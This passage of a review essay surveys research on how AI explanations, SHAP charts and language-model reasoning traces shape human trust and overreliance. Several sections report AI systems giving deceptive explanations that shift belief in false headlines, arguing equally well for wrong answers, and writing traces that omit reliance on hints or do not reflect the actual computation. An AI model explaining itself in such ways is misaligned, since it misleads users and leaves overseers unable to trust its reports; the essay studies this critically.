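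One person with a rearranged chart wrote that having a college education, being married and being white indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense". Another, who had a correct chart, approved of the program for predicting higher earnings for widowed people, "since they are more likely to inherit assets". The survey participants could not explore the data themselves, and no real customer depended on their answers, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But the 11 people in the first study had the data in front of them and still missed most of the problems.

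As Jacovi and colleagues would predict, people used these stories to fill gaps in the explanations, but they did not fill them with motives. The charts showed which features raised a prediction but not why, so people supplied reasons from what they knew about marriage, careers and inheritance. They could do this without thinking of the program as an actor. Some of their confidence also came from other people. One participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Making machines seem less human may therefore not be enough to prevent misreading.

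Better charts may help more. In the survey, people read the simpler model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and were more sceptical of the program when the labels were wrong.

### Cats, dogs and patches of grass

An explanation that makes no sense to people can also lower their opinion of a system. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) asked 60 students to review 40 pictures of cats and dogs, each with a label that supposedly came from a classifier. Depending on the group, 95% or 70% of the labels were right. Some students saw no explanation. Others saw boxes around distinguishing features such as the eyes, ears and snout, and the rest saw boxes around the background or nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew all the boxes by hand.

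The students then looked at 50 new pictures, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the classifier would get each one right. Finally, they estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Those who had seen boxes in odd places predicted significantly more mistakes than either other group, although they had seen just as many correct labels. They also gave significantly lower percentage estimates than students who had seen no boxes. Boxes around the telling features did not significantly raise the number of correct labels students predicted or their percentage estimates, but with only about ten students for each combination of accuracy and explanation, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

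Nourani and colleagues point out that an odd box could still be faithful, since a classifier may really identify dogs by the grass behind them. A faithful explanation could therefore make an accurate system look worse than it is. But the students had some reason to doubt the classifier, because they had to predict how it would do with pictures it had not yet classified, and a classifier that relies on grass might fail with a dog on a sofa. Their doubts would be mistaken only if the new pictures were as easy for it as the old ones.

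Some data scientists justified a mislabeled chart, but these students apparently could not justify a box around a patch of grass. One likely reason is that everybody knows how to tell a cat from a dog, and knows that grass has nothing to do with it. Almost any fact about a person could be related to her income, so it is much easier to make up a reason why it matters.

### A consistent story can be false

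The test that Jacovi and colleagues propose does not require an explanation to be faithful, so a reader could end up with a story that fits everything she has seen but is wrong about how the system works. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) calls the attribution of human intentions a "double-edged sword" because it can make an explanation more convincing without making it more faithful.

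Jacovi and colleagues reply that an explanation people can read is unlikely ever to be completely faithful to a complex system, because it has to simplify. People also accept explanations from one another without proof that they are correct. On their view, faithfulness is useful because it helps a reader's mental model of the system stay consistent with further observations, but the model can stay consistent without it. They add that many of the tests researchers have developed to judge explanations in fact detect contradictions, including one that checks whether people can predict what the system will do.

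This reply is persuasive for someone who can keep testing the system, but less so for someone who sees only a few decisions and can't choose which. Suppose one film review in 500 mentions Iran, and a reader thinks the program relies only on words like "disappointed". If she checks 50 reviews at random, the probability that none mentions Iran is (499/500)⁵⁰, or about 90%, so she would probably find nothing to contradict her false belief. She could discover the error by changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the original review, but her belief gives her no reason to try this.

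Jacovi and colleagues recommend that systems let readers ask such "what if" questions and that explanations include every relevant part of the story. Completeness alone isn't enough, because a complete story can be false. A car's program could report that debris covered the camera, that it therefore misread the sign, and that it would otherwise have slowed down, when in fact it had never processed the sign. The car's owner might discover this by cleaning the camera and driving down the road again. But someone who gets one refusal from a loan program and cannot try other applications has no way to find a contradiction. Almost any story will seem coherent to her, so she has to depend on the explanation being faithful.

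## Why an explanation makes advice easier to accept

A rejected loan applicant who cannot test the explanation she is given can only decide whether to accept it. People also accept many explanations they could have tested, and psychologists were studying how easily this happens long before computers produced explanations.

Chanowitz, Langer and Blank (1978), in *The mindlessness of ostensibly thoughtful action*, reported three field experiments. In the best known, a researcher asked people at a library's copying machine to let them go first. According to Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, when the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. But 93% also agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies".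 Psychologists call this a placebic explanation, a statement that has the form of a reason but gives no information.

Other people heard the same requests from a researcher with 20 pages to copy. Chanowitz and colleagues had predicted that people would pay attention to the content of a reason if the favour took some effort, and their results supported this. They concluded that people often respond to small, familiar requests without thinking about the words, because they are used to hearing a request followed by a reason.

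The experiment involved 120 people, or about 20 for each combination of reason and favour, so the difference between 60% and 93% is about seven people. It also tested kindness rather than belief. Letting a stranger copy five pages takes a minute or so, and people don't need a good reason to do it, whereas accepting a machine's advice also involves believing that the advice is right.

### A salad and a song contest

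Eiband and colleagues tested whether empty reasons would work for an app. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan meals for an imaginary mother, a 47-year-old nurse who wanted to lose weight. She liked salad least and wanted to eat something else if this did not affect the result too much. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

Ten people used the app without explanations, ten received empty ones and ten received real ones. One empty explanation was that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The real ones mentioned calories, nutritional values and how certain the system was about its recommendation. Four people in each of the two groups that received explanations chose the salad, and nobody in the group without explanations did.

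A study this small can show very little. If four of the 20 people with no explanations or empty ones would have chosen the salad regardless of what they read, chance would put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. The tie between empty and real explanations is even less informative, because when four people out of ten choose something, the true share among people like them could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests and reported only a tendency.

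The empty explanations were also not completely empty. One promised that the user would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal, since the algorithm had calculated it. The four people who read this and chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have believed the promise. The salad was not clearly a mistake either, because the mother was willing to eat it if it made enough difference.

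In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) found no such effect with explanations that were fluent but baseless. Eighty people read the lyrics of ten old Eurovision songs, listened to 20 seconds of each and judged whether it had come first or last. They then saw the predictions of a supposed AI system, which was right half the time, and could change their answers. Half the participants also read a paragraph explaining each prediction. To produce these paragraphs, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to explain.

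In both groups, people changed their minds in only about 8% of the cases where the system disagreed with them. Seven of the 40 people who read explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who read none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the bogus explanations did not raise agreement, but the experiment doesn't show that they lowered it either. People who read them reported slightly more trust in the system, although only 31 of the 80 participants answered the questions about trust.

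The participants had some reason to rely on their own judgment, because they had heard the music and thought the system knew only the lyrics, the artist and the country. None of them pointed out that some explanations praised qualities such as the singer's delivery, which the system could not have heard. People planning the mother's lunch had much less information to judge by, since they could not easily work out for themselves how much a salad would help her.

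### When more agreement helps

If an explanation makes people more willing to accept advice, its effect on the quality of their decisions depends on how often the advice is right.

Imagine a system that answers yes-or-no questions. Without explanations, its users accept 70% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 80% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question ends up with the right one, so the share of questions that users get right is

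accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*)

where *p* is the share of the system's answers that are right, *a* is the share of right answers that users accept, and *w* is the share of wrong answers that they accept. The table shows what happens over 100 questions.

| Right answers from the system | Users correct, without explanations | Users correct, with explanations | Wrong answers accepted, without | Wrong answers accepted, with |
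|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 66 | 71 | 10 | 13 |
| 60 | 62 | 62 | 20 | 26 |
| 40 | 58 | 53 | 30 | 39 |

The explanations lead users to accept 10 more of every 100 right answers from the system, and 15 more of every 100 wrong ones. If *p* is the share of the system's answers that are right, users' accuracy improves when 10 × *p* is greater than 15 × (1 − *p*), or when the system is right more than 60% of the time. Below that, accuracy falls. But users accept 30% more of the system's errors in every row of the table, including the one where their accuracy improves.

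Explanations make advice easier to accept, which matters when some mistakes are worse than others. A doctor who accepts a wrong "no tumour" may do far more harm than one who rejects a right answer and orders another scan. A hospital could therefore reasonably decide against explanations even if they make its doctors more accurate on average.

The explanations in this example also make users worse at telling good advice from bad. Users accept right answers 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones without explanations, but only 15 points more often with them.

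### Explanations, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that measured these acceptance rates among 308 American adults. Participants answered eight hard yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers did not tell them that Theta was right about only four of the eight. Some of Theta's answers came alone, and others came with a paragraph of supporting facts, three links to sources, or both.

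| What came with the answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with so many wrong answers because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. By the calculation above, if people responded to other systems in the same way, explanations would improve people's accuracy with any system that is right more than about 29% of the time, though people would also accept more of its errors.

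Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. When responses gave no sources, explanations of right answers scored 5.52 on average and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. The scores were so close partly because the researchers had asked ChatGPT why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it made a good case for both.

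Links to sources did better on their own, raising agreement with right answers and lowering it with wrong ones. Adding a paragraph of explanation to the links brought agreement with wrong answers back up to 76.9%. With these figures, adding the paragraph would improve accuracy only if the system were right more than about 57% of the time.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, those who did click gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click them. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues warn that useless or broken links could do harm by making an answer look better supported than it is.

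People also noticed when an explanation contradicted itself. Theta wrongly answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, making Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. This comparison is less reliable than the others because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and those three questions may have differed in other ways.

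### False reasons for false headlines

People often have a view about a news headline before they get advice on it. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 Americans each rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). An AI system then labelled each headline true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. About half of the labels were wrong. Some participants saw only the labels, while others also saw explanations. The researchers had generated these explanations with GPT-3, an early language model, and selected them for quality.

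A wrong label by itself raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. The explanations made the wrong labels more persuasive, but most of the change in belief came from the labels alone.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They suggest this may be because false claims are more novel or surprising. A simpler possibility is that people had less room to change their ratings when the explanation was honest. Someone who already thinks a headline is false can't lower her rating much after reading why it is false.

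Some deceptive explanations would not have supported the label even if everything in them had been true. These were less effective at making people believe false headlines, by about 0.35 points, but they made no significant difference for true headlines. Participants who did well on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better protected. Participants who said they knew more about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation.

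An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also includes about 600 people who rated trivia instead of headlines. One example labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive. Flight recorders are bright orange, so anyone persuaded by that explanation ended up with a correct belief.

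### Good prose about bad forecasts

A language model can also turn the output of an older explanation method into readable prose. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps readers judge a forecast, using GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in place of people with little technical training. They calculated SHAP scores for a program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use, and a language model then explained each forecast in a few plain sentences.

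In one task, these readers judged how large the error in a forecast would be. They were right 41.7% of the time when they had the scores and the program's past performance, and 39.2% of the time when they also had the written explanation. The explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the five tasks.

In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues gave some readers an explanation that belonged to a different week. Readers' confidence averaged 3.81 out of 5 with no written explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. They conclude that merely having text raises confidence. This is plausible, but the increases are tiny, and the one for mismatched explanations narrowly missed statistical significance.

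The researchers spoiled some of the forecasts by replacing the household's past consumption with false figures, far too low for cold weeks and far too high for warm ones. They then asked readers whether each forecast was reliable. Readers identified 30% of the spoiled forecasts as unreliable when they had no written explanations, but only 15% when they had them. The researchers had asked for explanations of what the program did with the false figures, so an explanation could be faithful to the program and still make a worthless forecast look sensible.

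The explanations also made readers accept slightly more of the sound forecasts, 98.3% instead of 95%. By the same calculation used for yes-or-no questions, these explanations would improve accuracy only if more than about 82% of the forecasts were sound, a much higher threshold than in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

All of these results come from two language models responding to text. Lukassen and colleagues think people might be even more easily reassured, but they have not tested this on people.

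### Habit, effort, understanding and information

If people accept reasons out of social habit, almost any sentence with "because" in it should work, at least when little is at stake. The copying machine results fit this well, and the nutrition app results fit it weakly. But contradictions and bad logic made the people who read about Brazil and the headlines less willing to agree. They were therefore paying some attention to what the explanations said, so habit can't be the whole reason they accepted wrong answers.

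People may also accept an explained answer because it saves them the effort of checking. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment could write a follow-up question for Theta if they were not satisfied. They did so for 65% of the wrong answers given alone, but for only 28% of those given with an explanation.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations that were easier and harder to check. Participants saw photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI system that was right 75% of the time advised them. Some explanations listed the main ingredients the system had recognised, and others showed four meals it had classed as similar. In one case, the system mistook churros with chocolate sauce for sweet potato fries with barbecue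 sauce. Anyone who compared the churros with the four pictures could see the mistake.

When the system was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time if they saw pictures and 48% if they saw ingredients. But 65% said they trusted the system more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists too much trouble to examine and just accepted the advice. In a separate experiment, where people predicted the system's decisions, they rated the lists as more demanding than the pictures.

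People may also accept advice because they feel they understand it. In Eiband and colleagues' experiment, eight of the ten people who read empty explanations said they felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data and reached its results. Six of the ten who read real explanations said so, and only two of the ten who read none. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine took its responses to be at least partly an account of how it had reached its answers, which is one way an explanation can give people a false picture of how a system works. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected that interpretation.

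A feeling of understanding could well make people stop looking for mistakes, but neither experiment tested this. People might equally accept the advice first and then feel that they understand it.

Some of the extra agreement is also reasonable, because many explanations contain information. In the experiment with photographs of meals, people were right 46% of the time without advice, 68% with advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. Someone who learns the populations of Brazil and South America has a better reason to accept Theta's answer than someone who reads only "no".

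A good case for an answer is evidence that it is right only if a wrong answer would be harder to support. With people, this is often true. Suppose a friend answers 70% of your questions correctly, and can back up 80% of her right answers with facts and figures but only 20% of her wrong ones. If she backs up an answer, the probability that it is right rises from 70% to about 90%. Now suppose a language model is also right 70% of the time but makes an equally good case for every answer. Unless you check its facts and figures, the probability stays at 70%.

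Theta's explanations were rather like this, since people rated them as equally good for right and wrong answers. A reader who responds to them as she would to her friend's is using an inference that works well with people. She can make that inference without believing that Theta has a mind, and whether that belief would make her more trusting is a separate question.

These causes can work together, and most experiments cannot separate them. Eiband and colleagues recommend comparing real explanations both with no explanation and with empty ones, which give no information, so that researchers can tell what the content adds. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Danry and colleagues included a group with empty explanations. Their results on contradictions and bad logic show that content matters, but not how much people would have agreed with an empty explanation.

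### Deciding before seeing the advice

If people accept advice to save effort, making them think before they see the advice might help. Buçinca and colleagues found a hint of this in 2020, when they asked 11 people to think aloud while judging the meals. Eight preferred the explanations with pictures, although most people in the original experiment had preferred the lists. The researchers suspect that having to talk made people think harder about the explanations.

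In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this idea by making people wait for the advice, letting them choose whether to see it, or asking them to give their own answer first. They called these measures cognitive forcing. Danry and colleagues report that the measures significantly reduced overreliance in decisions about food, but that people found them more demanding. According to *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), asking people to decide first reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but also lowered their reported trust in the system.

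Spillner and colleagues then used the same measure on a different task and got the opposite result. They showed 298 people the grades, family background and finances of 15 university students and asked whether each student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system gave advice, which was wrong for four of the 15 students. About half of the participants saw the advice immediately, and the rest decided for themselves first and could then change their answer. Some people in each group also saw which three facts about the student had supposedly mattered most.

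Deciding before seeing the advice raised the odds that people would accept wrong advice by about 58%. Explanations had no significant effect on these odds, whether or not people had decided first, but they did affect reported trust. On a five-point scale, people who had decided first reported slightly more trust with explanations than without (3.34 against 3.20), while people who saw the advice immediately reported slightly less (3.09 against 3.25). Reported trust correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often people agreed with the system.

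The result surprised Spillner and colleagues, who suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to a second opinion. Another possibility is that some people first made the same mistake as the system, so they would have had little reason to think again when its advice agreed with them. Their answers also had no real consequences, and the experiment included only four pieces of wrong advice, so the result may depend as much on the four students in those cases as on deciding first.

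The song contest suggests that people's confidence in their own judgement affects whether they accept advice. Participants there had also decided first, but they switched in only 8% of the cases where the system disagreed with them, compared with 35% in the experiment where people judged students. Yet accuracy before any advice was similar in the two tasks, with 63% to 70% of songs and 67% of students judged correctly. Most people probably trust their judgement of a song more than their reading of a table of grades. Someone who isn't sure of her first answer may give it up as soon as a machine disagrees, even if she spent a long time on it.

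## When a language model writes out its reasoning

Many chatbots now display a reasoning trace, the text a language model produces before it answers. In a long trace, the model may restate the question, try an approach, check the result and start again, over hundreds of short paragraphs. In the experiments on headlines and South America, by contrast, researchers had a model write explanations to support answers that were already fixed. A trace comes before the answer and can help produce it, so readers have better reason to treat it as a record of how the model reached the answer.

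Developers have models write traces because this improves the answers. A language model writes one small piece of text at a time, and whatever it has written becomes input for the next piece. A model that has written down that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 can add them to get 17 × 24. Developers also train models by rewarding right final answers. This makes traces that lead to right answers more common, but it doesn't reward traces for accurately describing what went on inside the model.

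DeepSeek's R1 model makes its whole reasoning trace available, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller model may write the summary, or that the user may see only a label such as "reflecting" or "planning". Someone who opens a chatbot's "thinking" panel may therefore be reading one model's summary of another model's trace.

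### An impression of deliberation

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which bus will get her to the station by 10:00 on the morning of 4 July 2026. Its written reasoning might read: "I first assumed the weekday timetable applied, then reconsidered, because 4 July is a Saturday. The 10:05 would be too late, so the 9:20 is best." Or it might read: "4 July 2026: Saturday. Saturday buses: 9:20, 10:05. Needed by 10:00. Answer: 9:20."

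Both versions give her the same facts about the buses. The first reads as if someone made an assumption, noticed a mistake and changed their mind, while the second reads like a calculation. But "I first assumed" does not show that the weekday timetable ever affected the answer, because the model could have picked up the phrase from human writing.

Even a silent wait can make a model seem thoughtful. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) had 240 Americans use GPT-4o for writing or advice, and delayed its replies so that they began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Participants rated the replies as less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 out of 7) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), although the same model wrote them all. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.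 Participants' trust in the information did not differ significantly with the wait.

In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), 234 people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Before the advice appeared, two groups saw five seconds of "thinking". One group read a short statement that the chatbot aimed to be supportive, and the other read that it aimed to rely on expert knowledge. A third group saw no thinking. The researchers used the same instructions to generate everyone's advice, so the statements did not affect it. Supportive thinking raised ratings of the chatbot's emotional responsiveness from 35 to 49 out of 100, and expert thinking raised ratings of understanding and trust from 62 to 72. One participant felt that the chatbot was "deliberating my circumstances".

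The group that saw no thinking also had no five-second wait, which may explain part of these differences. The wait can't explain why supportive thinking scored ten points higher than expert thinking on emotional responsiveness, since both of those groups waited equally long.

### How closely a trace follows the computation

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a trace as faithful when all the information in the question that matters to the answer reaches the answer through the trace. If the model can also get from the question to the answer without using the trace, the trace may look convincing even though it didn't produce the answer. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models sometimes rely on the trace and sometimes bypass it, and that this depends largely on how difficult the question is.

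Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a small program to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the trace. They compared its predictions with those another model made from the text so far. On questions that mostly required recall, the program could predict the answer long before the other model could, so much of the trace came after the answer was more or less settled. On graduate-level science questions, both predictions improved together for DeepSeek-R1, and somewhat less closely for OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

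Phrases like "I reconsidered" can also reflect a change inside the model. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the model's internal activity also shifted a lot. It was less clear whether the phrase and the shift came at the same point in the trace.

Researchers can also test whether a trace affects the answer by altering it. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by small open models, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for a set of harder reasoning problems. In the school problems, the model usually continued as if the altered step were not there.

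These three figures also reflect different kinds of alteration, since the researchers changed numbers in the mathematics problems and statements in the others. When they changed numbers in harder arithmetic problems, 64.5% of the answers were wrong, so difficulty seems to be the main reason the figures differ. The experiment shows how tightly the text constrains the answer, but text could constrain the answer without correctly describing the model's computation.

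Traces also leave things out. Jia and Mu cite earlier work in which models trained to reason acknowledged relying on a hint in the question less than 20% of the time. Someone who reads a trace that omits the hint finds a complete argument for the answer and no sign that the model relied on anything else.

Even when a trace affects the answer, it can be hard to see which part matters. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model 50 times from each point in its traces and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, a step about a possible error "in the problem setup" made no difference. After a later step with much the same wording, about the position of one point, the share of restarts that reached that answer rose from about 52% to 94%.

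People are also bad at telling which earlier sentence in a trace a later one depends on. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, deleted single sentences from traces to see which later sentences changed. They then asked 80 people with degrees to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one that a later sentence depended on. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one trace about a man running sprints, the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on an earlier sentence in which the model had written that it would break the problem down step by step, not on the one that gave the distance.

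This test was harder than anything most readers need to do. The problems were easy enough that the models solved them all, and deleting a sentence changed what the model wrote next but not necessarily its answer. Still, the result fits Jacovi and colleagues' account of misreading, because readers chose the sentence that made the best story.

### Whether readers catch the mistakes

A reader may not care how the model works if its written reasoning helps her notice a wrong answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people find mistakes in step-by-step reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI system's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the system's reasoning. The researchers had checked that the original reasoning was sound, then planted mistakes in some of it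 by leaving out a necessary step, inserting a contradiction or inventing a detail.

| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed most contradictions and inventions, and trusted the system less when these were present. They overlooked most missing steps, which are harder to notice than a contradiction because the reader has to work out what should have been there. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

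Participants who missed a planted mistake agreed with the verdict about as much as those who read sound reasoning (4.08 versus 4.21), while those who noticed one agreed less (3.30). Noticing the mistake may have lowered their agreement, or people who already disagreed may have looked harder for mistakes.

People also reported errors less often when the wording was confident, in 40.5% of explanations with phrases such as "it is evident that" compared with 47.0% of those with neutral wording. These averages appear to include the sound explanations, so some of the drop may be due to fewer false alarms. Confident wording had no significant effect on agreement or trust.

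The experiment had no group that saw a verdict without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning makes people more critical or more compliant. Park and colleagues also asked everyone directly whether the reasoning contained an error, a reminder people don't get when they read a model's reasoning in daily life.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati did include a group without explanations. They recruited five groups of 25 high school graduates and gave them problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, meant to be too hard for them to solve but not to follow. Each person judged eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Besides the traces and summaries, the researchers tested explanations that a different model wrote afterwards, giving arguments either only for the answer or both for and against it.

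| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the full trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no trace, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones, about as good as people who read arguments on both sides. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. That conclusion better fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as the explanations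 in Kim and colleagues' experiment did.

Each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so a seven-point difference, such as the apparent advantage of two-sided arguments when the answer was wrong, could easily be due to chance. The traces did not make people accept more wrong answers, but they didn't help people reject them either, and readers still accepted more than half.

People were poor judges of whether a trace showed how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said that a trace had helped them understand this in 56.5% of cases. They said the same of 83% of the one-sided arguments, although a different model had written these after the answer was fixed. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged the answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful (55.8% correct) than when they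 found it unhelpful (66.7%), perhaps because a trace that is hard to follow is sometimes a sign of a wrong answer.

A trace can also distract people from information that they have and the system lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people predicted which job candidates would be hired. In the second half, they could see how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, which was the most important of the three facts that determined the outcome. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this information. Participants decided first, then saw the AI's recommendation with either its reasoning or just the words "AI is thinking".

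Those who saw only the label ended up agreeing with the AI in 77.3% of cases, compared with 81.3% for those who saw a short version of the reasoning and 81.7% for those who saw a long version. Knowing about personality improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the label group, but by only 16.2 and 15.0 points in the groups that saw reasoning. These effects are modest, but since every group knew that the AI was "thinking", the difference must come from seeing the reasoning.

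### A reasoner that seems to know better

Lack and colleagues propose that the wording of a system's trace helps explain why people who read it let the system's judgement replace their own. They argue that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which people use for their own deliberation, encourage readers to describe the system as thinking. Readers then see it as something they could hand a difficult judgement to.

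But seeming to think is not enough to make people defer to a machine. We believe that other people think, yet most of us would not ask a stranger to work out the dose of a drug. Lack and colleagues call anthropomorphism the "vehicle" of deference, but argue that people defer because they also believe the system knows better than they do. They trace this belief to the old idea that machines are precise and objective, and to a long run of studies reporting that AI had outperformed doctors, few of which were designed well enough to show it. They cite an experiment in which an explanation contradicted known medical facts, and some participants supposed that "the model must know something I don't".

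On this account, a reasoning trace is dangerous because it gives a fallible system the signs people normally use to recognise an expert. A reader may also generalise too far. If a program detects pneumonia well and seems to reason like a doctor, she may expect it to recognise rarer diseases too, because a doctor who can detect pneumonia can usually recognise those as well.

Lack and colleagues accept that reasoning traces can make answers more accurate and help developers moderate a model's output. But they object to showing reasons to users, and conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for them. They would rather have the kind of evidence that drug trials provide. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients get better. Even a perfectly faithful trace would not replace such evidence, since it might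 describe how the model reached a wrong answer.

Lack and colleagues collected no data to test this argument, and much of the evidence they cite concerns other kinds of explanation, often in medicine. To test it, researchers could give some people traces that read like deliberation and others traces that read like calculations, and separately vary what people learn about the system's expertise. If the argument is right, traces that read like deliberation should increase acceptance mainly among people who believe the system knows more than they do.

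The claim that people must see a thinker behind an answer before they can defer to it on a hard question is doubtful. A student who checks her homework against a textbook's worked solution may give up her own answer at once without imagining anyone's thoughts. A user could read a model's reasoning trace the same way.

The recommendation also depends on the premise that people decide worse with reasons than without them. The hiring experiment supports this for people who have information the system lacks, but the results on the exam problems suggest the opposite, at least for full traces.

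### What a reader can check

One argument for keeping reasoning traces visible is that they contain usable information despite their faults. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanations of itself. For the best models, the explanations corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions, and the researchers drew the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead. Text unrelated to how a model decides would be very unlikely to improve predictions this much. However, models made these predictions, and people may learn less from the same text.

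Traces may also become more faithful. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats their unfaithfulness as a research problem rather than a reason to give up on them, and describes training methods that push a model to rely on the steps it writes.

A stronger reply is that a reader can often check a step without knowing whether it is faithful, just as the robot's user could check whether the dishwasher had been closed. The woman with the bus to catch can look at a calendar, and would have reason to doubt the answer if the trace had called 4 July 2026 a Friday. Only the trace's facts and logic matter when she uses it as evidence about the bus, but its faithfulness matters a great deal if she wants to know whether the model tends to overlook weekends.

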